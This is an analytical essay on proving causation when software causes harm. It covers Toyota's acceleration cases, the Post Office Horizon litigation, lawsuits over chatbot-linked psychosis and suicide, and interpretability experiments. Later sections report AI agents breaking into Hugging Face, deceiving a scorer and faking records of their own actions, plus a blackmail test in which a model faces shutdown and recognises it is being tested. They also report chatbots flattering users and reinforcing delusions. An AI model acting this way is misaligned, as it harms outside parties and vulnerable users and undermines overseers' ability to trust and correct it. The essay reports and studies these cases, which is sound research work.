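The Camry had two sensors on the accelerator pedal, so that each could check the other, but both signals went through the same chip. A fault in that chip could make both signals wrong in the same way. The software also kept no record of its failures, so after a crash nobody could look up whether a task had stopped.

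### Two crashes in the same model

In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma when her 2005 Camry would not slow down. The car left long skid marks and ran into an embankment, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. At the trial of *Bookout v. Toyota* in October 2013, the software expert Michael Barr told the jury that the failure of Task X could explain the crash and that a software fault had probably caused it. Toyota blamed driver error. The jury awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

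The leading federal case concerned Ida St. John, who was 83 when she crashed another 2005 Camry in Georgia in April 2009 (Fisk and Callahan, *Toyota Loses Bid to Get Acceleration Suit Thrown Out*, 2013). She testified that she had stopped at a stop sign outside a school and that the car "just went wild" when she took her foot off the brake. It crossed the school grounds and hit a brick column at the gymnasium, although she said she was trying to brake. Insurance Journal's *Toyota Must Face Trial in Federal Sudden-Acceleration Case* (2013) reports that Toyota had by then settled claims over the lost value of its cars for about $1.6 billion, but that settlement is not evidence that software caused any particular crash.

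The failure of Task X fits Bookout's crash better than St. John's. A throttle that stays where it was can explain why a moving car won't slow down, but not why a stopped car takes off. James Selna, the federal judge in California, therefore barred Barr from testifying in St. John's case about the failure of Task X, but let him say that stopped tasks lead to unpredictable results. The Parlodel judges had similarly distinguished evidence that the drug narrows an artery from evidence that it bursts one.

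Another expert, Carl Muckenhirn, had found a bug that would have explained St. John's account. He said that in certain circumstances it could reset the target throttle angle from 6.5 degrees (idle) to 84 degrees (wide open). But he admitted that nobody had tested this, although it was testable, so Selna excluded this theory. Selna also barred the experts from saying that a software defect had caused the crash, because without a specific defect the connection was "too tenuous".

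Selna nevertheless let the design-defect claim go to a jury. Georgia law did not require the estate to identify the precise defect, and Georgia courts had accepted circumstantial evidence when a defect destroyed its own evidence, as when a tyre bursts. He thought the same reasoning should apply to software that leaves no trace of its failures. The jury could hear that the software had many weaknesses and decide whether to believe St. John. If she had not pressed the accelerator, he reasoned, the car must have malfunctioned.

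### From "can fail" to "did fail"

The experts had good evidence that the code could fail dangerously, which is general causation. To conclude that the code caused St. John's crash, the jury would have to rule out the rival explanation, that she had pressed the wrong pedal. This is differential etiology with two possible causes, and the answer depends on how common each one is.

Suppose 50 drivers of such cars crash each year because they press the wrong pedal, and one because the software opens the throttle. Before the jury hears any evidence about a particular crash, the odds are 50 to 1 against the software having caused it. Now the driver testifies that she was braking. If every driver whose software failed says this, and so do 80% of those who pressed the wrong pedal, because they sincerely believe they were braking, her testimony multiplies the odds that the software was responsible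 by 1/0.8, or 1.25. The probability that it was responsible is still only 2.4%.

Physical evidence can change the odds much more. If skid marks from hard braking appear in half of the software crashes but only 1% of the wrong-pedal crashes, finding them multiplies the odds by another 50. The odds are then 1.25 to 1 in favour of the software, a probability of 56%. Bookout had evidence of this kind. In St. John's case a witness had seen fresh tire marks, but one of her own experts conceded that the marks did not settle whether she had been in control of the car.

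Reading the code shows that the software could cause crashes, but not whether it would cause one a year or one in a thousand years. If the rate were one in a thousand years, the software would be an unlikely explanation even given the skid marks. Complaints don't establish the rate either. A keyword search of Toyota's database for unintentional acceleration produced about 60,000 results, but the Toyota executive who described the search thought most of them concerned a different problem with the Camry.

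Selna was right that the car must have malfunctioned if St. John never touched the accelerator. But to decide whether to believe her, a jury needs some idea of how often cars malfunction in this way. His ruling left the jury to decide with little more than its impression of a witness who had since died. His argument about the missing records was better. He wrote that an empty failure log would have supported Toyota, but without a log the lack of evidence is "merely inconclusive". Toyota had designed the software and was much better placed than St. John to make it keep a log.

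The ruling's treatment of specific and vague theories is harder to defend. Selna excluded Muckenhirn's theory of a specific bug because it hadn't been tested, yet it was the experts' most useful idea because a test could have shown it was wrong. He admitted the broader claim that memory corruption can have unpredictable effects, partly because nobody could test all of the more than 16 million possible combinations of stopped tasks. Not demanding an impossible test is fair, but an expert who reads the ruling may conclude that it is safer not to look for a particular bug. No jury heard the case, because Toyota began negotiating settlements of the remaining injury claims that December.

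### The Post Office's error logs

Records of the kind that Toyota's software did not keep were available in the English litigation over Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built for the Post Office. From about 2000 it ran in thousands of branches, many owned by self-employed subpostmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch, the Post Office usually demanded that the subpostmaster make it up, and it prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

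The law made it hard for subpostmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, English prosecutors had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless someone produces evidence that it doesn't. Fujitsu held most of that evidence, so subpostmasters who had not seen it could say only that the figures were wrong.

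About 550 subpostmasters sued. In *Bates v Post Office (No 6)*, decided in December 2019, the judge, Peter Fraser, had to assess how reliable Horizon was. The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, worked through thousands of Fujitsu's incident reports and its log of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing. The two sides' experts agreed there was strong evidence that at least 12 bugs, and perhaps as many as 29, had caused lasting errors in branch accounts.

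In 2015, a subpostmaster recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. When the screen did not respond properly, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so her branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu searched its records and found 112 similar duplicates over five years. Here the logs link a known bug to a particular sum in a particular branch, a connection none of the experts could make for St. John's Camry.

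Fraser found that the original Horizon was not remotely robust, and that the version introduced in 2010 was better but still had many bugs. He compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's records without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied.

The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, had argued statistically that bugs affected too small a share of Horizon's accounts to explain much of what the claimants had lost. Fraser rejected his calculations. Such an argument can mislead even if the share is small, because the people in court are not a random sample of users. Suppose that Horizon produced three million monthly branch accounts and that bugs caused a false shortfall in one in 10,000 of them, or 300 in total. If the Post Office pursued 1,000 subpostmasters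 over unexplained losses, and 300 of them had these false shortfalls, 30% of those pursued would owe nothing, even though 99.99% of the accounts were free of such errors.

The judgment established that Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so, but not which of the claimants' shortfalls were false. A few days earlier, the Post Office had agreed to pay £57.75 million to settle the case. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021 without needing to find that a bug had caused each shortfall. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so if the case depends on Horizon's figures, serious doubt about their reliability is enough to undermine it. St. John's estate had the burden of proof, so the same doubt about the Camry's software would not have been enough for the estate to win.

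In January 2025 the British government asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption that computers work properly. The presumption is reasonable for a simple device like a clock, which anyone can check against another clock. For software like Horizon, it requires the accused to prove a fault from records that only the other side holds.

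## Case evidence that an AI system caused harm

Companies that run chatbots often hold records much like Fujitsu's, because their servers normally store every message and reply. When a user falls ill or dies, investigators may be able to read every reply the user received. But they lack a good estimate of how often similar people come to the same harm without using a chatbot.

### What incident counts measure

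A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database, which publishes accounts submitted by the public. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to search the news. Both depend mainly on press reports, so they usually include a case only if a journalist found it newsworthy. Like the databases of drug reactions, neither records how many people used the product, so neither can give an incident rate.

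New reporting laws will not fill the gap soon. Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. These include a death after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage. A suicide after months of conversation with a model would probably not qualify. The office keeps the reports confidential and is due to publish anonymized annual summaries from 2027.

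The reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers any death or serious harm to health, but only from systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. A general chatbot usually isn't classed that way. A law of July 2026 also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so the article will probably produce few reports before then. A company must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, so the number of reports will depend partly on how readily companies blame their own products. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, but it does not require the office to publish a count.

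OpenAI's own figures are more informative. In October 2025 the company estimated that, in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that is roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

OpenAI could calculate a rate per user, which the incident databases cannot do, but it had no comparison group. Suppose that 1.5% of people make a suicide plan in a given year, close to what surveys of American adults find, and that each would mention it to a chatbot in five of the 52 weeks. About 0.14% of users would then mention a plan in any one week even if the chatbot had no effect on them. Other assumptions could make the expected figure much lower or higher, so OpenAI's 0.15% is not evidence for or against an effect.

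Deaths must also be compared with a background rate. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year, and some of them would have talked to the chatbot about suicide because they were already suicidal.

A company could learn more by assigning users at random to two versions of a model and comparing how many later show signs of illness. Software companies routinely run tests like this. The result would show whether one version was worse than the other, but not whether either was worse than using no chatbot.

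### A relapse after a return to ChatGPT

The clinical evidence on chatbots and delusions consists mostly of case reports. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional whose psychosis returned after she resumed using ChatGPT. Before her first episode, she had a history of depression, anxiety and ADHD, but not of psychosis.

After 36 hours without sleep while on call, a woman began using GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wanted to know whether he had left behind a digital version of himself. She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" information about him. Its replies included a warning that it could never replace him, but also a claim that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and an assurance that she was not crazy but "at the edge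 of something". A few hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with him. She recovered and went home after seven days. Three months later the delusions came back, and she spent another three days in hospital.

This looks like a dechallenge and a rechallenge, but the chatbot was not the only thing that changed:

| | Before the first admission | In hospital | Before the second admission |
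|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Heavy use (GPT-4o) | Apparently stopped | Heavy use (GPT-5) |
| Sleep | Very little | Medication to help her sleep | Little, because of air travel |
| Methylphenidate, a stimulant | Taking it | Stopped | Restarted |
| Venlafaxine, an antidepressant | Taking it | Reduced | Restarted |
| Antipsychotic drug | None | Started | Stopped |

The case is very weak as a rechallenge, because lost sleep, the stimulant, or the end of antipsychotic treatment could explain the relapse without ChatGPT.

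The Naranjo questionnaire would not solve the problem. ChatGPT would get 2 points because the illness followed its use, 1 because she improved without it and 2 because the illness returned, less 1 for the other possible causes. The total of 4 would make it a "possible" cause. Methylphenidate would get one point more, because doctors know that stimulants can cause psychosis, and would therefore count as a "probable" cause.

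The chat logs are better evidence than the relapse. Pierre and colleagues concluded from them that ChatGPT had helped to form the first delusions and was not just their subject, as a television or radio often is. But they also say that the second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement, which supports the view that its role was coincidental. By then GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, and the patient found it "much harder to manipulate". If she needed GPT-4o's agreeable replies to become psychotic, she should not have relapsed without them. However, the first episode may have left her more vulnerable to a second, so GPT-4o could still have contributed to the first.

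Her lack of sleep is harder to classify than the drugs. Her work caused the first sleepless stretch, but she spent the following night talking to ChatGPT. If the conversation kept her awake and the lack of sleep made her psychotic, the chatbot was part of the causal chain whatever it told her. In that case, more cautious replies might not have prevented the illness.

In Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University neuropsychiatrist not involved in the case, says the chatbot is unlikely to be the sole cause. Pierre prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis" to "AI psychosis", according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

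### Later reports

The cases that doctors published in 2026 have similar problems. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, described a man in his 30s whose chatbot backed up his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but attributed the episode to a substance he had taken. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, described a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages on her phone, including replies suggesting she had supernatural powers. The messages began three months before she came to hospital. She also had a cold, a fever, a racing heart, confusion that came and went, and a week without sleep, so her doctors had to consider a physical illness.

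In a third case, a 19-year-old man was already receiving treatment for psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026, *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*). The chatbot could not have caused an illness that doctors had already diagnosed, though it may have made treatment harder. The case also shows why finding more chatbot use among psychotic patients would prove little about causation. People may turn to chatbots because they are becoming ill, so researchers would have to record chatbot use before the first symptoms.

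Pierre and colleagues mention an earlier patient who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. This kind of case is much easier to judge because doctors have known for generations that bromide can cause psychosis, a blood test can detect bromide, and the chat log can be checked for the chatbot's advice.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, published in August 2026, included seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and none was a cohort study. In the seventh, researchers sent chatbots messages from simulated users who became steadily more delusional. The chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees and were especially likely to do so when the user only hinted at them.

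*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism in which a vulnerable user becomes deluded partly because the chatbot flatters him and makes things up. The simulations support the first step by showing that chatbots reinforce delusions. Only the case reports support the next step, that this reinforcement makes people ill who would otherwise have stayed well.

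### What courts have decided

In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become absorbed in conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. The judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling did not decide whether the app caused the boy's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide that question.

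Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after he died by suicide at 16. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. His parents allege that it isolated him from his family and gave him detailed instructions, and that OpenAI failed to warn them of known dangers. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and blames his "misuse" of it. According to OpenAI's account of the chat logs, reported in Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, he wrote that he had had suicidal thoughts since the age of 11, that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help, and that a higher dose of a medication had made him suicidal.

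Both sides rely on the same logs, and OpenAI accuses the family of quoting them selectively. The full logs are under seal, so outsiders cannot check either account. Both accounts could be true, because Raine could have been at serious risk before he used ChatGPT, and its replies could still have made his death more likely.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve such cases against OpenAI, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or told people how to harm themselves. Six months later the proceedings had reached the stage of choosing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

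More suits followed in October. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT gave them "AI-induced psychosis". "AI-induced" means that AI caused the psychosis, which Pierre's term leaves open.

As of late November 2026, no judge or jury appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused a user's death or psychosis. OpenAI has also been contesting points other than causation. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that, in suits over a mass shooting in Canada, the company argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a threat. If courts accept such arguments, some cases may end before anyone examines causation.

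Eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI on October 14 may not have to prove that it injured any particular person. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main allegation is that the company claimed its products were safe when they were not. Like the investors in *Matrixx*, the states are suing mainly over what a company told the public. In a recent case of this kind against Meta, a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations of state law, which at $5,000 each produced a penalty of $375 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

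### The user's earlier condition

OpenAI will probably point to earlier illness in many of these cases, as it has in Raine's. Such a history does not by itself show that the chatbot was harmless, since that depends on how likely the harm would have been without the chatbot.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people with certain risk factors has a psychotic episode in a given month, and that heavy chatbot use raises this to 3 in 1,000. The probability that the chatbot caused a given heavy user's episode is then 2/3, or 67%, even though every patient had risk factors. Suppose also that among people who have just stopped treatment for psychosis, 40% relapse without a chatbot and 60% with one. The probability that the chatbot caused a given relapse is then only 20/60, or 33%. The chatbot adds 20 relapses per 100 people in the second group, compared with 0.2 episodes per 100 in the first, yet no plaintiff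 in the second group could meet the civil standard on these figures alone.

American law generally makes a defendant pay for worsening an existing illness, but only for the added harm. In July 2026, a man with bipolar disorder brought such a claim, alleging that ChatGPT deepened delusions he already had and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. His logs could show whether an idea first appeared in his messages or in ChatGPT's replies. This would help separate ChatGPT's contribution from that of his existing illness, but it would not show how severe the episode would have been without the replies.

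Mathias Habib died in April 2026, aged 15, after three months of conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his family's claim that the police found no mental illness or family conflict, and named the conversations as a contributing factor. This is an argument by elimination, but some teenagers die by suicide without any cause that their families or the police can identify. The content of the conversations is better evidence, particularly if ChatGPT's replies introduced ideas about death that he had not raised.

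A chatbot may also be accused of contributing to two harms. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including the belief that she was spying on him, but concedes that he was "more than ready to believe" them. In April 2026 a federal judge let the estate's suit continue alongside a separate one over Adams's death. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the judge's reasoning that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death and whether it caused Soelberg's are not necessarily the same question. A jury could reasonably connect ChatGPT's replies about his mother with the killing but doubt that they led to the suicide.

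### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Records connect the agents' own actions to the intrusion, and there is no user whose illness could also explain the harm. It is harder to establish why the agents did it. A program's motive can only mean the goal that best explains what it wrote and did.

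OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and on 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

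The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. Wijk and colleagues concluded that their main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents on the board had already found a way to produce correct answers. Their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained as instructed, but OpenAI's scorer did not read the transcripts. An investigator who saw only the intrusion would have been unlikely to discover this false belief.

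The researchers looked more closely at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The agents' reasoning showed an interest in the scorer in 97 cases, in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89, and in helping other agents in 21. The main motive was the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%, though Wijk and colleagues say these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

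These percentages are much less certain than the general conclusion. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the researchers had AI agents classify them and did not have time to check the results carefully. The classifying agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. Most transcripts were also missing small parts, and in about 7% the agents under study had faked some records of their own actions, apparently only as small experiments. The general conclusion does not depend on any one classification, because it also fits the agents' behavior before the attack, when they put a great deal of work into deceiving the scorer although they already had a way to get the answers.

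The test itself probably contributed. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the required way, and Wijk and colleagues say that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received such a task. Since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, it could compare those given impossible tasks with those given possible ones, much as in a cohort study. Suppose that 35% of all the agents had impossible tasks, but 70% of those on the message board did. The relative risk of joining the board would be (70/35)/(30/65), or about 4.3. This would be good evidence because the agents did not choose their tasks. However, they did recruit one another, so their decisions were not independent.

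### Written reasoning as a patient's history

An agent's written reasoning can serve a purpose similar to the patient history a doctor usually takes before ordering tests. The agent writes it while acting, whereas a patient may give a history months later for a lawsuit. But the reasoning can be incomplete, just as a patient may leave something out or not know it.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Newer models' written reasoning may leave out less, and a long task may force a model to write more of its reasoning down. Still, the experiment shows that written reasoning can look complete but omit what decided the answer.

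Mention of a motive in a model's reasoning is therefore stronger evidence that the motive was at work than its absence is evidence that it was not. Suppose the reasoning mentions a motive in 25% of the cases where the motive is at work and in 1% of the cases where it is not. A mention then multiplies the odds that the motive was at work by 25, while the absence of a mention reduces them only slightly, multiplying them by 0.75/0.99, or about 0.76.

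Wijk and colleagues found many passages in the agents' transcripts about getting past automatic security checks but very few, and only weak ones, about hiding from people. If 20 of the agents had meant to hide from people, and each independently had a 25% chance of writing that down, the probability that none did would be 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. But about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model. If its training had taught it to leave such thoughts out, all the copies might do so, and reading more transcripts would not help. The researchers say they cannot rule out stronger examples of concealment.

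The chatbot lawsuits often lack even this evidence. GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case and in the first episode that Pierre described, normally answers without writing out its reasoning first, so the logs contain its replies to the user but no record of how it arrived at them.

METR wants future investigations to ask whether a particular part of a model's training produced its misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The August investigation did not cover that question. Wijk and colleagues also had no access to the research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not query it either. They therefore couldn't rerun the test to see whether the agents would still attack if told that the scorer would not read their transcripts.

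## Experiments on a model's internal workings

Unlike Wijk and colleagues, a researcher who can still run the model can replay a conversation, change something inside the model partway through, and see whether the reply changes. This can be very good evidence of what produced a reply, but a plaintiff would still need other evidence that the reply made someone ill.

### Why a network is not like source code

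The experts who examined Toyota's software could follow it because programmers had written it as a set of separate tasks. Nobody writes the steps a language model follows. Its developers write a fairly short program that sets up a network, and training then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts text well. Anyone who has the file of weights can read every number in it, but will not find a line that makes the model flatter the user.

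A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers that each change it. The last layer turns the list into a probability for every possible next token. Researchers call the numbers computed along the way activations. Unlike the model's weights, activations change with the text.

A neuron is the unit that produces one of these numbers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that most neurons do several unrelated jobs, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A concept usually corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, which researchers call a feature. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few patterns chosen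 from a very large set. They then look at the texts in which a feature is strongest and label it, for example "Texas". A circuit is a group of features that strengthen or weaken one another as the model computes its output.

The label is only a guess based on when the feature is active. To find out what the feature does, researchers have to change it.

### Removing, adding and swapping

Write the activations at one point in the model as a vector h, and let v be the direction of a feature, scaled to length 1. The dot product h·v measures how much of the feature is present. The two simplest changes are

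ablation: h → h − (h·v)v

steering: h → h + αv

Ablation removes the feature. Steering adds more of it, or subtracts some if the multiplier α is negative. If the activation vector is h = (3, 4) and the feature's direction is v = (1, 0), ablation gives (0, 4), and steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4). In activation patching, researchers run the model on two texts and copy some or all of the activations from one run into the other. They let the model continue from the altered activations and compare its output with that of an unaltered run.

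Lindsey and colleagues used a form of patching on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. When they asked it to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered Austin. It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might simply have memorized that Austin goes with Dallas. To find out, they did the following:

1. They ran the model on the Dallas sentence and found a group of active features related to Texas.
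2. They changed Dallas to Oakland and found a group related to California in the same role.
3. They ran the Dallas sentence again, but suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones.
4. The model answered Sacramento, although the sentence still mentioned Dallas.

If the model had used only a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should have made no difference. In another test, suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those for naming a capital. The team also found signs of a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas, so the two-step explanation is correct but incomplete.

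Lindsey and colleagues found the features using a "replacement model", the term a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, uses for a model in which more readable parts stand in for some of the original ones. It had 30 million features and only approximated the original, so they treated its diagrams as hypotheses and tested them by changing the real model. They say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. An expert who showed a jury only the Dallas experiment would give the jurors much too favourable an impression of the method.

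### A rechallenge without a patient

Ablating a feature is like stopping a drug, and restoring the feature is like restarting the drug. The French doctors who tested bromocriptine had only one patient, but a researcher can start thousands of identical copies of a model from the same point in the same conversation. Spontaneous recovery, memory of the last test and the expectation of feeling ill can affect a patient's results, but they don't affect the copies'. The researcher can also make a change of the same size in a random direction, which serves as a placebo.

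Suppose a chatbot told a user to stop taking his medication, and an expert suspects that a feature related to flattery caused the advice. She regenerates the reply from the same conversation 1,000 times with the model intact and 1,000 times with the feature ablated. The replies vary because the model chooses its words partly at random. The advice appears in 400 of the intact runs and 100 of the ablated ones. The relative risk (RR) is therefore 4, and the formula (RR − 1)/RR gives a 75% probability that the advice depended on the feature.

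Each run replays the user's own conversation, so the expert doesn't have to show that he resembles the people in a study. She does need the version of the model he used and any hidden instructions the company had given it. She must also check that the ablation didn't reduce the bad advice simply by damaging the model, since a model that writes nonsense also gives bad advice less often.

### A feature for bad characters

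OpenAI has found a feature whose effects are closer to the harms that people sue over. Other researchers had discovered that training a model further on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could make it start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for its cause inside GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case.

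Researchers trained versions of GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a version trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features. They kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most during the training on incorrect advice, steered the model with each, and picked the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest was most active in passages where morally questionable characters speak, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers.

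Subtracting the feature gives better evidence than adding it. Many chemicals will make a rat ill at a large enough dose, and adding enough of a feature may likewise produce behaviour that normally has another cause. If the misbehaviour lessens when researchers subtract the feature, it probably depended on the feature to some extent.

Testing 1,000 features and reporting the best ten risks picking some that worked by luck, but these ten worked across several misaligned models. Later studies also support the finding. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested four open-weight (publicly downloadable) models. Steering single features made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified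 the relevant patterns before any harmful training and compared them with random patterns of the same size.

Researchers still disagree about the explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another explanation, that the harmful training damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. The paper leaves to future work an experiment that could distinguish between the two explanations.

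The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while ordinary tests detected no misbehaviour until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. But Wang and colleagues say this was a relatively easy case, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, could produce it at will, and had a copy of the model from before the harmful training.

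This study would be of little use to the Raine family. Steering with the feature makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, whereas the family alleges that ChatGPT isolated their son and gave him instructions. There is also no public evidence that the feature was active in ChatGPT's replies to him. The stroke plaintiffs had a similar problem when they relied on a report of coronary spasm.

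### Words the model does not write

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a way to read from a model's activations the words it is disposed to use, even if it never uses them. For each token, they calculated the direction that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. The directions that are strong at a given moment identify the words.

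For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the text "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears on the list, although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache note that brain researchers would like to run such an experiment but cannot yet do so.

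The team then turned to a scenario that tests whether a model will resort to blackmail. Sonnet 4.5 plays an office assistant and reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the assistant down. As it read them, the list included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". Perhaps the model behaved well only because it recognized a test. To find out, the researchers ablated the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to testing:

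| | Model untouched | Test-related words ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrote that it was in a test | 71% of runs | 3% of runs |
| Model attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

If the ablation made no difference, all 13 attempts would fall among the ablated runs only about 1 time in 10,000. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the runs used only six prompts. The model still refused in 93% of the ablated runs, often on ethical grounds, so recognizing the test was at most part of the reason it behaved well.

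In another external commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, found the swaps compelling but was more hesitant about the blackmail result. The model writes out its reasoning before it acts, so the ablation may have changed its later reasoning only by stopping it from writing words like "test".

The untouched runs give some evidence against this. In 29% of them, about 52 runs, the model did not mention a test, yet it never attempted blackmail. If leaving out the words were enough to raise the rate to 13 in 180, the chance of seeing no attempts in 52 runs would be about 2%. Nanda also expects part of the effect to be real. Banning the words from the output while leaving the activations alone would be a direct check.

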